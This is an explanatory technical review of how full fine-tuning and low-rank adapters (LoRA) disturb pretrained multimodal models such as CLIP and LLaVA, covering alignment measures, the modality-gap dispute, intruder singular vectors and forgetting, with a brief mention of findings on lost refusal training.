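# Full fine-tuning versus low-rank adapters: how each disturbs what a multimodal model learned in pretraining

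## Multimodal models and the two ways of fine-tuning them

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. In pretraining, its developers train it on a very large, general dataset, and it learns to match pictures with the words that describe them. To adapt the model to a particular job, such as sorting satellite photographs, people usually continue training it on a smaller set of examples of that job. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the job is called the target task.

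Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, the numbers that make it up, and can damage abilities the model already had. The two common methods are full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The evidence is mixed on whether full fine-tuning does more damage, as many practitioners believe, to the match between images and text, to general skills, and to the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Adapters usually preserve more capability at ordinary settings, but full fine-tuning with a small learning rate (the size of each training step) sometimes preserves as much, and several studies found that adapters were worse at preserving refusals.

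### CLIP

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built at OpenAI. One of its two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers), and the other, the text encoder, turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, solely to match captions with images.

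At each training step the model receives a batch of N pairs. It computes the cosine of the angle between every image embedding and every caption embedding, which gives an N × N table. The N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatched ones. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

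L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

In the first logarithm, each image is a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options. In the second, each caption is the question and the N images are the options. Training this way is called contrastive training. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so the right caption had to score higher than 32,767 others. The loss only compares images with texts, so it pushes each embedding closer to its partner than to the rest but doesn't fix where any embedding should lie.

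A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories for which it never saw a labelled example, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per category ("A photo of a {label}."), runs the captions through the text encoder, and picks the category whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. For example, OpenAI's web page introducing CLIP describes telling dogs from cats by checking whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" is the likelier match for each picture. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training on ImageNet's labels.

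In zero-shot classification, the caption embeddings take the place of a classifier's weights, so accuracy depends on the image and text encoders remaining aligned. Zero-shot accuracy on other datasets is therefore a convenient measure of how fine-tuning has changed a CLIP model.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. It consists of a vision encoder (often CLIP's image encoder or a related one), a language model, and a projector that connects them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple and much-copied version. CLIP's encoder produces a grid of features for the image. The projector, which is a single matrix in LLaVA, converts each feature into a vector of the same width as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the words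 of the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained the projector and the whole language model on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images, which a text-only GPT-4 had written from captions and object positions. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both stages. The loss in both stages measures how well the model predicts the words of the answer. Unlike CLIP's loss, it never compares an image with the wrong captions. The match between images and text in a model like LLaVA therefore depends on whether the language model can use the projector's output, rather than on cosine similarities between image and text embeddings.

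Larger models follow the same plan with far more data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector (in this model, a small two-layer network called the "merger") on 67 billion tokens, followed by stages that train the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The Qwen team mixed text-only data into the later stages to preserve the language model's abilities. Building a vision-language model therefore already involves extensive fine-tuning, and developers have to guard against damaging those abilities in the process.

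Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that the language model has usually gone through safety training before it is trained on images. Safety training makes a model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. A multimodal model built this way learned to refuse from text alone, and its visual training came afterwards.

Not every model has this history. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from base language models, which have had no instruction tuning and normally have few trained refusals to lose. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that most modern vision-language models include some safety tuning of their own. Some of the newest models don't add vision in a separate step. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) mixes images into training from the start, and lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among models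 that also use visual data while training the base model. Adding vision to a language model pretrained on text alone is still common, however, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026).

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

All these models are transformers, networks whose layers mostly multiply their input by matrices of weights. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, has four such matrices: query, key, value and output. The feed-forward layer after it, also called an MLP, has two or three more.

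Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, producing a new set of weights as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adapters to reduce the memory and storage this requires. A copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned copies need about 35 terabytes. With small adapters on the query and value matrices, each task adds only 35 megabytes to a single shared copy. The idea that LoRA also protects what the model already knows gained ground later.

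LoRA replaces a pretrained weight matrix W₀ by

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. Training updates only A and B, while W₀ stays frozen. The product BA has the same shape as W₀ but a rank of at most r, which limits the directions in which the weights can change.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor. With only B at zero, B changes on the first step and A starts changing on the second.

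The constant α sets how strongly the adapter affects the model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing α by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α rather than on the rank, and reports that experiments favour an α of twice the rank. After training, one can add the product to W₀, and the model then runs as fast as it did before the adapter was added. Subtracting the product restores the original weights.

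*SPACE* (2026) lists the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B as having 32 layers and a width of 4096. Its attention matrices are 4096 by 4096, so full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers in each one. LoRA at rank 8 trains 4096 × 8 numbers for B and 8 × 4096 for A, a total of 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of all 32 layers have 4.2 million trainable numbers, compared with 1.07 billion in the matrices themselves. The saving shrinks as the rank grows, and at rank 2,048 the adapter is as large as the matrix it modifies.

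These counts cover only the numbers that are trained. Adding BA to W can still change all 16.8 million numbers in W from their pretrained values, because BA generally has no zero entries.

### Which parts train and which stay frozen

"Full fine-tuning" rarely trains the whole multimodal model, and a "LoRA" run often trains some parts in full. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two methods on CLIP with the text encoder frozen in both. The earlier *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) puts its adapters on the image encoder's attention matrices and trains the projection and classifier in full. In work on vision-language models, *SPACE* erases chosen concepts from a model, and *Read Before You Use* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL to make better use of stored images. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026)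 adapt language models to 3D objects in *Projector Is All You Train*.

| Set-up | Image or 3D encoder | Projection or projector | Language side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, full | all weights | trained | text encoder frozen, new classifier trained |
| The same, LoRA | rank 8 on query and value | trained in full | text encoder frozen, new classifier trained |
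| LLaVA, second stage | frozen | trained | all weights |
| Qwen3-VL, after the first stage | all weights | trained | all weights |
| *SPACE* | frozen | trained in full | LoRA |
| *Read Before You Use* | frozen | frozen | LoRA, rank 16, on attention and MLP |
| Iskandar and colleagues, projector only | frozen | trained | frozen |

These choices affect what a comparison can show. If the vision encoder is frozen, as in LLaVA, it computes the same features for a picture before and after fine-tuning, so any damage must be in the projector or the language model. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder.

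Researchers have not settled on which parts to freeze. The survey *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people typically train the projector and selected layers of the language model. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence on freezing the vision encoder as mixed, though training the encoder helped its own embedding model a great deal. Some researchers choose which parts to train with the aim of limiting forgetting. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) updates either the attention matrices alone or only the MLP matrices that detect features, leaving out the MLP matrix that writes the result back, on the hypothesis that unrestrained writing back causes much of the forgetting. Iskandar and colleagues go further and train only the projector, which by definition leaves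 the language model's text abilities unchanged.

### Forgetting and singular vectors

In this field, forgetting means that fine-tuning has lowered a model's performance on something other than the target task. For example, a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite photographs may become worse at recognising flowers. Ideally, researchers would compare the model's performance on its pretraining data before and after fine-tuning, but in practice they use other tests as substitutes. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model on mathematics or code, then averaged its scores on three tests of common sense and school science. A model's scores on tests like these can stay the same even if it has lost an ability they don't measure.

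The same study uses singular value decomposition to examine how fine-tuning changes the weights. This method breaks any matrix into a rotation, then a stretch by different amounts along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular vectors are the directions of those axes, on the input side and on the output side, and the singular values are the amounts of stretch. For example, a matrix that triples horizontal lengths and leaves vertical lengths unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. In a large weight matrix, the directions with the largest singular values account for most of what the matrix does to a typical input. Researchers can therefore compare these directions before and after fine-tuning to see whether they have changed.

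### The argument in four links

The case against full fine-tuning is a chain of four claims, and researchers dispute every one of them.

1. Full fine-tuning moves the weights more freely than LoRA, because no limit on rank holds it back. Yet Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it left the strongest singular vectors nearly in place, while LoRA introduced strong new ones.
2. The freer movement changes the features that the model computes for inputs unrelated to the target task. How much they change may depend more on the learning rate than on the method.
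3. The changed features break the match between images and text. But features can also change harmlessly: if all image and text embeddings turned by the same rotation, every cosine between them would stay as it was.
4. Safety training is lost along with the rest. Zong and colleagues remark that one might expect LoRA to do less harm here, since it modifies fewer parameters, but the LLaVA models they tested complied with harmful requests more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning on the same data.

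## What cross-modal structure is and how its loss is measured

Cross-modal structure is the learned arrangement of image and text representations that lets a model match a picture with its description. In CLIP, one can write it as a table of the cosines between any set of images and captions. An image matches correctly if its own caption has the highest cosine in its row, so the margin over the best wrong caption matters much more than the size of the cosine itself. *Mitigate the Gap* (Eslami and de Melo, 2024) found that the average cosine between images and their own captions in OpenAI's CLIP is only about 0.22, an angle of roughly 77 degrees.

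### Image features can be good while the match is poor

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested separately what CLIP's image and text embeddings encode and how well CLIP matches them, using scenes of simple coloured objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen embeddings, named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings, where guessing would give 12%. But when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

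The researchers then used swapped captions as wrong answers to train a single matrix that multiplies the text embeddings before the comparison. Accuracy rose to 95% with both encoders frozen. The information about which colour went with which object was already in both embeddings, but in directions that did not match between the two.

Fine-tuning can therefore destroy information in the image features, or leave that information intact but break its correspondence with the text. A linear probe on those features detects only the first kind of damage.

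### The measures in use

In the table, vᵢ and tᵢ are the embeddings of image i and its caption, scaled to length 1, and a bar marks an average.

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-pair cosine | (1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ·tᵢ | Images with their own captions |
| Modality gap | ‖v̄ − t̄‖ | The average image with the average text |
| Embedding drift | 1 − cos(z₀, z) | An image's embedding before (z₀) and after (z) fine-tuning |
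| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | A set of image features before (X) and after (Y) |
| Attention entropy | −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ | How widely attention spreads over an image |
| Relative weight change | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖ | The weights before and after |
| Zero-shot retention | 100 × accuracy after / accuracy before | Performance on untrained tasks |

A higher cosine between matched pairs does not necessarily mean better matching, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the rankings unchanged. Eslami and de Melo trained CLIP models from scratch on 12 million pairs. Having the image and text encoders share most of their weights raised the matched-pair cosine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, from 0.40 to 0.54, but zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.9%. AlignCLIP, a version that also pushed dissimilar images apart during training, raised the cosine to 0.64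 and accuracy to 69.3%.

Attention entropy is measured only in the image encoder. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder cuts a picture into 49 patches, and the CLS token, a special position, collects information from them to form the embedding. The number aⱼ is the share of the CLS token's attention that goes to patch j. The entropy is 0 if one patch gets all the attention and log 49, about 3.9, if all patches get equal shares. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* averages the entropy over images, layers and attention heads, then reports the percentage change from the pretrained model. A rise or fall is not bad in itself.

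*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) built centred kernel alignment (CKA) on comparing examples with each other first. One measures how similar every pair of images is in the pretrained model, does the same in the fine-tuned model, and compares the two tables of similarities. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, ranging from 0 to 1. In the linear formula, X and Y have one row per image and one column per feature, with each column's average subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

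The CLIP study computes CKA on CLS token features in each of the encoder's 12 layers, using 200 or 222 unlabelled images from the target task, and averages the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual way of computing CKA can inflate the score when there are few examples. Scores from a few hundred images are therefore safer for ranking runs than as absolute values.

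Zero-shot retention directly tests how well a model matches images to text, but it needs labelled images, and the result depends on which tests are chosen. It also doesn't fall to zero when a model guesses at random. The pretrained model in the CLIP study scored 61.33% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, so random guessing would give about 1% accuracy and a retention of 1.6%.

### Similarity layer by layer in vision-language models

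A model such as LLaVA has no final pair of embeddings to compare. Each layer of its language model produces one vector per position in the sequence, and some positions belong to the image while others belong to words. To measure the match at a given layer, one can run N images through the model and, separately, their N captions. Averaging the layer's vectors over the image positions gives pᵢ, and averaging over the caption's positions gives qᵢ. The score for the layer is

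m = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, qᵢ) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(pᵢ, qⱼ)

The second term subtracts the similarity of mismatched pairs because vectors inside a language model often share a large common component, which makes every cosine high whether or not the caption fits. The image and caption need separate runs because, in a joint run, the attention layers carry image information into the word positions that follow. The two sets of vectors could then resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the caption's meaning.

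Plotting m against depth, before and after fine-tuning, shows where images and texts have moved apart. A fall in m is only weak evidence of damage, because the language model can learn to use visual tokens that point in very different directions from words. Confirming damage still requires checking the model's answers to questions about images.

### A rotation that leaves CKA at 1

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions. The captions "cat", "dog", "car" and "tree" lie on a circle at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and their pictures, one for each caption, lie at 10°, 100°, 190° and 280°. Every picture is 10° from its own caption and at least 80° from the others, so zero-shot classification labels all four correctly.

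Now suppose fine-tuning rotates every image embedding by 90° while the text embeddings don't move. The cat picture moves to 100°, where the nearest caption is "dog". The dog picture lands next to "car", the car next to "tree" and the tree next to "cat". Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

The rotation does not change CKA. The rows of X are (0.98, 0.17), (−0.17, 0.98), (−0.98, −0.17) and (0.17, −0.98), and both columns already average zero. XᵀX is twice the identity matrix, so its norm is √8. Rotating the features by the matrix Q gives Y = XQ, so XᵀY = 2Q, which has a squared norm of 8. YᵀY is also twice the identity, so CKA = 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1. The same holds for any set of features and any rotation, because multiplying a matrix by a rotation leaves its norm unchanged.

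The table adds two more cases. In one, the text and image embeddings rotate together by 90°. In the other, only the cat and dog pictures swap positions.

| | Before | Images rotate | Images and texts rotate | Cat and dog pictures swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| CKA with the original images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Matched-pair cosine | 0.98 | −0.17 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
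| Modality gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding drift | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

CKA is lower for the swap than for the rotation, although the rotation lowers accuracy twice as much. Embedding drift detects the rotation but has the same value when the text embeddings rotate too and nothing is lost. The modality gap is zero in every case.

A high CKA therefore shows that the images have kept their positions relative to one another. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA also implies that rotating and rescaling one set of features can bring it close to the other. A linear classifier retrained on the new features should then work about as well as before. But CKA doesn't measure whether the images are still near the right captions, because its formula doesn't include text embeddings. A low CKA doesn't prove damage, because stretching some features more than others lowers the score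 even though a linear classifier could undo the stretch.

A similar rotation has happened in a real model. In *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information*, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model from scratch on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, then continued training it on five portions of another captioned dataset. By the end, 99.8% of the COCO test images had turned by more than 30° from their original directions. The angles between pairs of images changed much less, by 10° or less for about three-quarters of the pairs. The captions also turned, but generally by less in each phase.

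The share of COCO images for which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 14.7% to 6.1%, while the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the image features fell only from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model was small and weak, and its image features also shifted somewhat relative to each other, so rotation may not explain the whole loss. CKA still predicted forgetting well in the fine-tuning experiments on OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that near-pure rotations were uncommon there.

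### The dispute over the modality gap

CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, even though it was trained to bring matching pairs together. Researchers disagree about what causes this gap and whether it is a defect.

*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) traces the modality gap to how training starts. Two randomly initialised encoders place all images in one tight cluster and all texts in another. The contrastive loss pulls each image towards its caption and pushes it away from the other captions. At first these forces flatten both clusters along the line that joins them. If images and captions pair off evenly, the pull and push along that line then cancel, and training moves the points only in the remaining directions. Every image ends up matched to its caption except for a constant offset at right angles to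 the differences within each cluster. The loss is then close to zero, because it depends only on comparisons, so little force remains to close the gap.

However, a gap can form without an initial separation. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the pair on identical images. They shifted the embeddings so that the two sets overlapped at the start and a linear classifier could tell them apart no better than chance. After training, the classifier separated them perfectly. Their averages were only 0.06 apart, so the experiment shows that the contrastive loss can create a gap, but not that it accounts for the full size of CLIP's. Another explanation for the gap is that captions leave out much of what an image contains.

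Chowers and colleagues call the gap a bug because, in their analysis, closing it leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the model's answers less likely to flip when the embeddings change slightly, for example through rounding or a rephrased caption. They confirmed this on many real models by moving one set of embeddings towards the average of the other.

Other experiments found that closing the gap can hurt. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, moved CLIP's images and texts towards each other in steps and tested zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets. The gap shrank steadily, while average accuracy rose a little and then fell. Let g be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The correction replaces each image x by x − αg and each class caption t by t + αg. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the score becomes

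(x − αg)·(t + αg) = x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. The third term gives each class a fixed bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the image. Suppose the right class leads a rival by 0.02, and g·t is 0.05 lower for the rival. At α = 0.5, where the two averages coincide, the rival gains 0.025 and overtakes the right class. Sato and colleagues found that classes with a larger bonus were predicted more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 across the datasets.

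This formula also helps reconcile the two results. If g is exactly at right angles to the differences between captions, as Chowers and colleagues assume, g·t is the same for every class, so the rankings don't change. The more a real model departs from that condition, the more a large correction can distort its predictions.

Retraining can also narrow the gap, with equally mixed results. *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP for one more pass over COCO. Directly minimising the distance between matched pairs, alongside a term that kept outputs near the pretrained model's, shrank the gap to about an eighth of its original size but lowered average zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets from 52.7% to 45.6%. Continuing with the ordinary contrastive loss in small batches widened the gap by 63% and lowered accuracy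 to 45.8%. The paper's own method, CLIP-Refine, pulls both members of a pair towards the same random vector, which keeps the embeddings spread out. It reduced the gap by 41% and raised accuracy to 54.7%.

Whether a smaller gap helps also depends on the task. In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the gap as 1 minus the cosine similarity of matched pairs, and cut it by 82% through fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.9%, but a standard captioning score rose from 0.21 to 0.33. The captioning model was trained on text embeddings and then given image embeddings, so it needed the two to be interchangeable, whereas classification needs only the right ranking. Fine-tuning on class labels can also widen the gap, but a change in the gap alone is weak evidence of whether images and text have become less well matched.

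### Why the adapter must be active

These measures describe a LoRA model only if the adapter is active during the test. Evaluation code that loads the standard CLIP encoder without the adapter's matrices tests the pretrained model. Embedding drift is then 0, CKA is 1 and retention is 100% for every LoRA run, however much the adapter has changed the model. This mistake is harder to make with full fine-tuning, which overwrites the weights, so it biases the comparison in favour of LoRA.

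Both CLIP studies compute zero-shot accuracy with the adapted image encoder, so the test includes the LoRA adapter. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, leaving the adapter out would have given every LoRA run roughly the pretrained score of 60.22% on CIFAR-100. The test must also include any part that the LoRA run trained in full, such as the projection in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*. Adding (α/r)BA to the pretrained weights before testing ensures that the adapter isn't bypassed.

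## How far and in which directions the weights move

The argument against full fine-tuning starts with parameter drift, the change in the weights between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. LoRA's rank limit restricts the directions of this drift but not its size.

### What the rank limit protects

With an adapter, a layer turns an input vector x into W₀x + (α/r)BAx instead of W₀x. The adapter first computes Ax, which consists of the r dot products of x with the rows of A. If x is orthogonal to every row, these are all zero and the layer's output is unchanged, whatever B contains. In a layer with k input dimensions, these unaffected inputs form a subspace of at least k − r dimensions. For a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, that is at least 4,088.

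In a small example, a layer has three inputs, W₀ is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and α/r is 1. The adapter has rank 1, with A the row (1, 1, 0) and B the column (0, 0, 2), so the bottom row of BA is (2, 2, 0) and its other entries are zero.

| Input x | Ax | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
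| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |

The first two inputs are orthogonal to A's only row, and so is every linear combination of them. The adapter therefore doesn't change the layer's response to any input in the plane they span. Full fine-tuning could change the response along all three input dimensions.

In principle, full fine-tuning also leaves a layer's output unchanged for some inputs. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive that one step of plain gradient descent adds −ηGXᵀ to the matrix, where η is the learning rate, the columns of X are the layer's inputs in that batch, and the columns of G are the gradients at its outputs. An input orthogonal to every column of X would be unaffected, but a batch can contain thousands of tokens, so few directions are likely to remain unaffected. LoRA's first step adds −η(α/r)²GXᵀAᵀA, which is the same update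 restricted to the r random directions in A.

Training then turns those directions towards whatever lowers the new loss, and nothing prevents them from overlapping with directions that older tasks rely on. Satellite and holiday photographs presumably share many features, so an adapter trained on satellite photographs could easily change how the model processes holiday ones. The guarantee also covers only one matrix at a time, so the model's final output would stay the same only if the input's features were orthogonal to the rows of A in every adapted matrix.

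### A low-rank change can be large

In the third row of the table, the input has a length of 1.41 and the output moves by 4, almost three times the input's length. If B were ten times larger, the output would move by 28 times the input's length, and the update would still have rank 1. An update of 0.1 times the identity matrix has full rank and moves the output for every input, but only by 10% of the input's length. Measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, the rank-1 update has a size of 2.83 and the full-rank one a size of 0.17.

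*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) reports that the adapter's singular values rise markedly during LoRA training. It also reports that RoBERTa, a small language model, showed a trade-off between the adapter's largest singular value and accuracy on BookCorpus, part of the model's pretraining text.

How far the weights move in full fine-tuning also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared Muon with the more usual Adam in full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B on mathematics and code. The cosine distance from the pretrained weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times larger with Muon. In the mathematics runs, where the paper measured forgetting, the models trained with Muon also forgot more, even though they learned the target task less well.

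### How much full fine-tuning moved and forgot in Llama-2-7B

Later papers often credit *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) with the finding that LoRA forgets less. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a text-only model, on code and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used about 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, for up to 16 passes. The adapters had ranks of 16, 64 and 256, covered every attention and MLP matrix, and used an α of twice the rank.

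The target score below is accuracy on HumanEval (writing short programs) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The general score is average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, so a lower score means more forgetting. All LoRA figures are for rank 256.

| Training | Target score, full | Target score, LoRA | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
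| Mathematics, continued pretraining, 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.2% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Code instructions, 8 passes full, 4 passes LoRA | 49.7% | 49.8% | 44.6% | 63.1% |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 passes | 64.2% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 59.9% |

The third row provides the strongest evidence for LoRA. The two models were equally good at code, but the fully fine-tuned one had lost far more general ability, so LoRA's advantage can't come from learning less. In continued pretraining on mathematics, by contrast, the two methods forgot about the same amount, while full fine-tuning learned much more. Biderman and colleagues note that the mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, which are closer to the original training text than code is. Each configuration ran at a single chosen learning rate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rank from that of step size.

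Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the change that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. In one 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix, it took more than 1,500 singular directions to account for 90% of the variance in the update. Across the model, the rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter after 250 million tokens, and it rose with further training. It was higher in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

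A high-rank weight change doesn't mean the task needed that many directions. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding faint random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. A low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't typically find it.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning keeps a weight matrix's strongest singular vectors closer to their pretrained versions than LoRA does, although these ranks might suggest the opposite. They studied Llama models from Biderman and colleagues, instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B models, and RoBERTa models that they trained themselves on six text classification tasks. All of these models are language-only.

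They call a strong new direction an intruder dimension, and count such directions as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values.
3. Compute the cosine of each with every singular vector of the pretrained matrix, and keep the highest.
4. If even the highest is below a threshold, such as 0.5, count the vector as an intruder.
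5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

A vector can be unlike every pretrained vector even though the pretrained vectors together span the whole space. For example, an equal mix of all 4,096 of them has a cosine of only 1/64, about 0.016, with each.

LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning. During training, an intruder's singular value grew and its vector moved towards the top of the ranking.

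*VeFA* (2025) argues that fine-tuning can reorder the singular vectors, which lowers the cosine between vectors in the same position without any loss of knowledge. This is a fair objection to position-by-position comparisons, but it applies less to the intruder count, which is found by checking each fine-tuned vector against all the pretrained ones.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix and changed its singular value from σ to λσ after training:

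W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here ΔW is the whole fine-tuning update, and u and v are the intruder's output and input vectors. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The researchers then measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | λ | Change in forgetting | Change in target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
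| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.7 | −4.3% | +0.3% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |

By contrast, scaling down a pretrained singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting, so the benefit was specific to scaling down intruders. This benefit varied a great deal between tasks and sometimes came with a drawback (second row).

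With a rank-8 adapter on RoBERTa, higher learning rates led to more intruders and more forgetting, although the models ended with similar accuracy on the task. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than the full fine-tuning baseline. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 in this experiment and 0.59 in the Llama models.

When α was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions and forgot more, at about the same task accuracy. These adapters also used little of their rank. The effective rank of a matrix, which measures how evenly its singular values are spread, stayed below 100 for an adapter of nominal rank 768, compared with above 400 for the full fine-tuning update.

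Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, adding each finished adapter to the weights before starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but as training continued, accuracy on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each adapter had left its own intruder dimensions in the weights. The researchers retrained the final classifier before every test, so an out-of-date classifier can't explain the fall.

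### Why full fine-tuning can forget more without intruders

These findings are in tension. Intruders cause forgetting, and full fine-tuning produces almost none, yet it usually forgets more after a single task.

Intruder singular vectors may account for only part of what LoRA forgets. A rank-1 adapter should add at most one per matrix. When Shuttleworth and colleagues cut those intruders to a tenth of their strength in RoBERTa, forgetting fell by only 10% to 36%, depending on the task. Some of the remaining forgetting may be a side effect of the intervention, since removing one singular vector doesn't restore the others exactly, but other changes to the weights seem likely to matter too.

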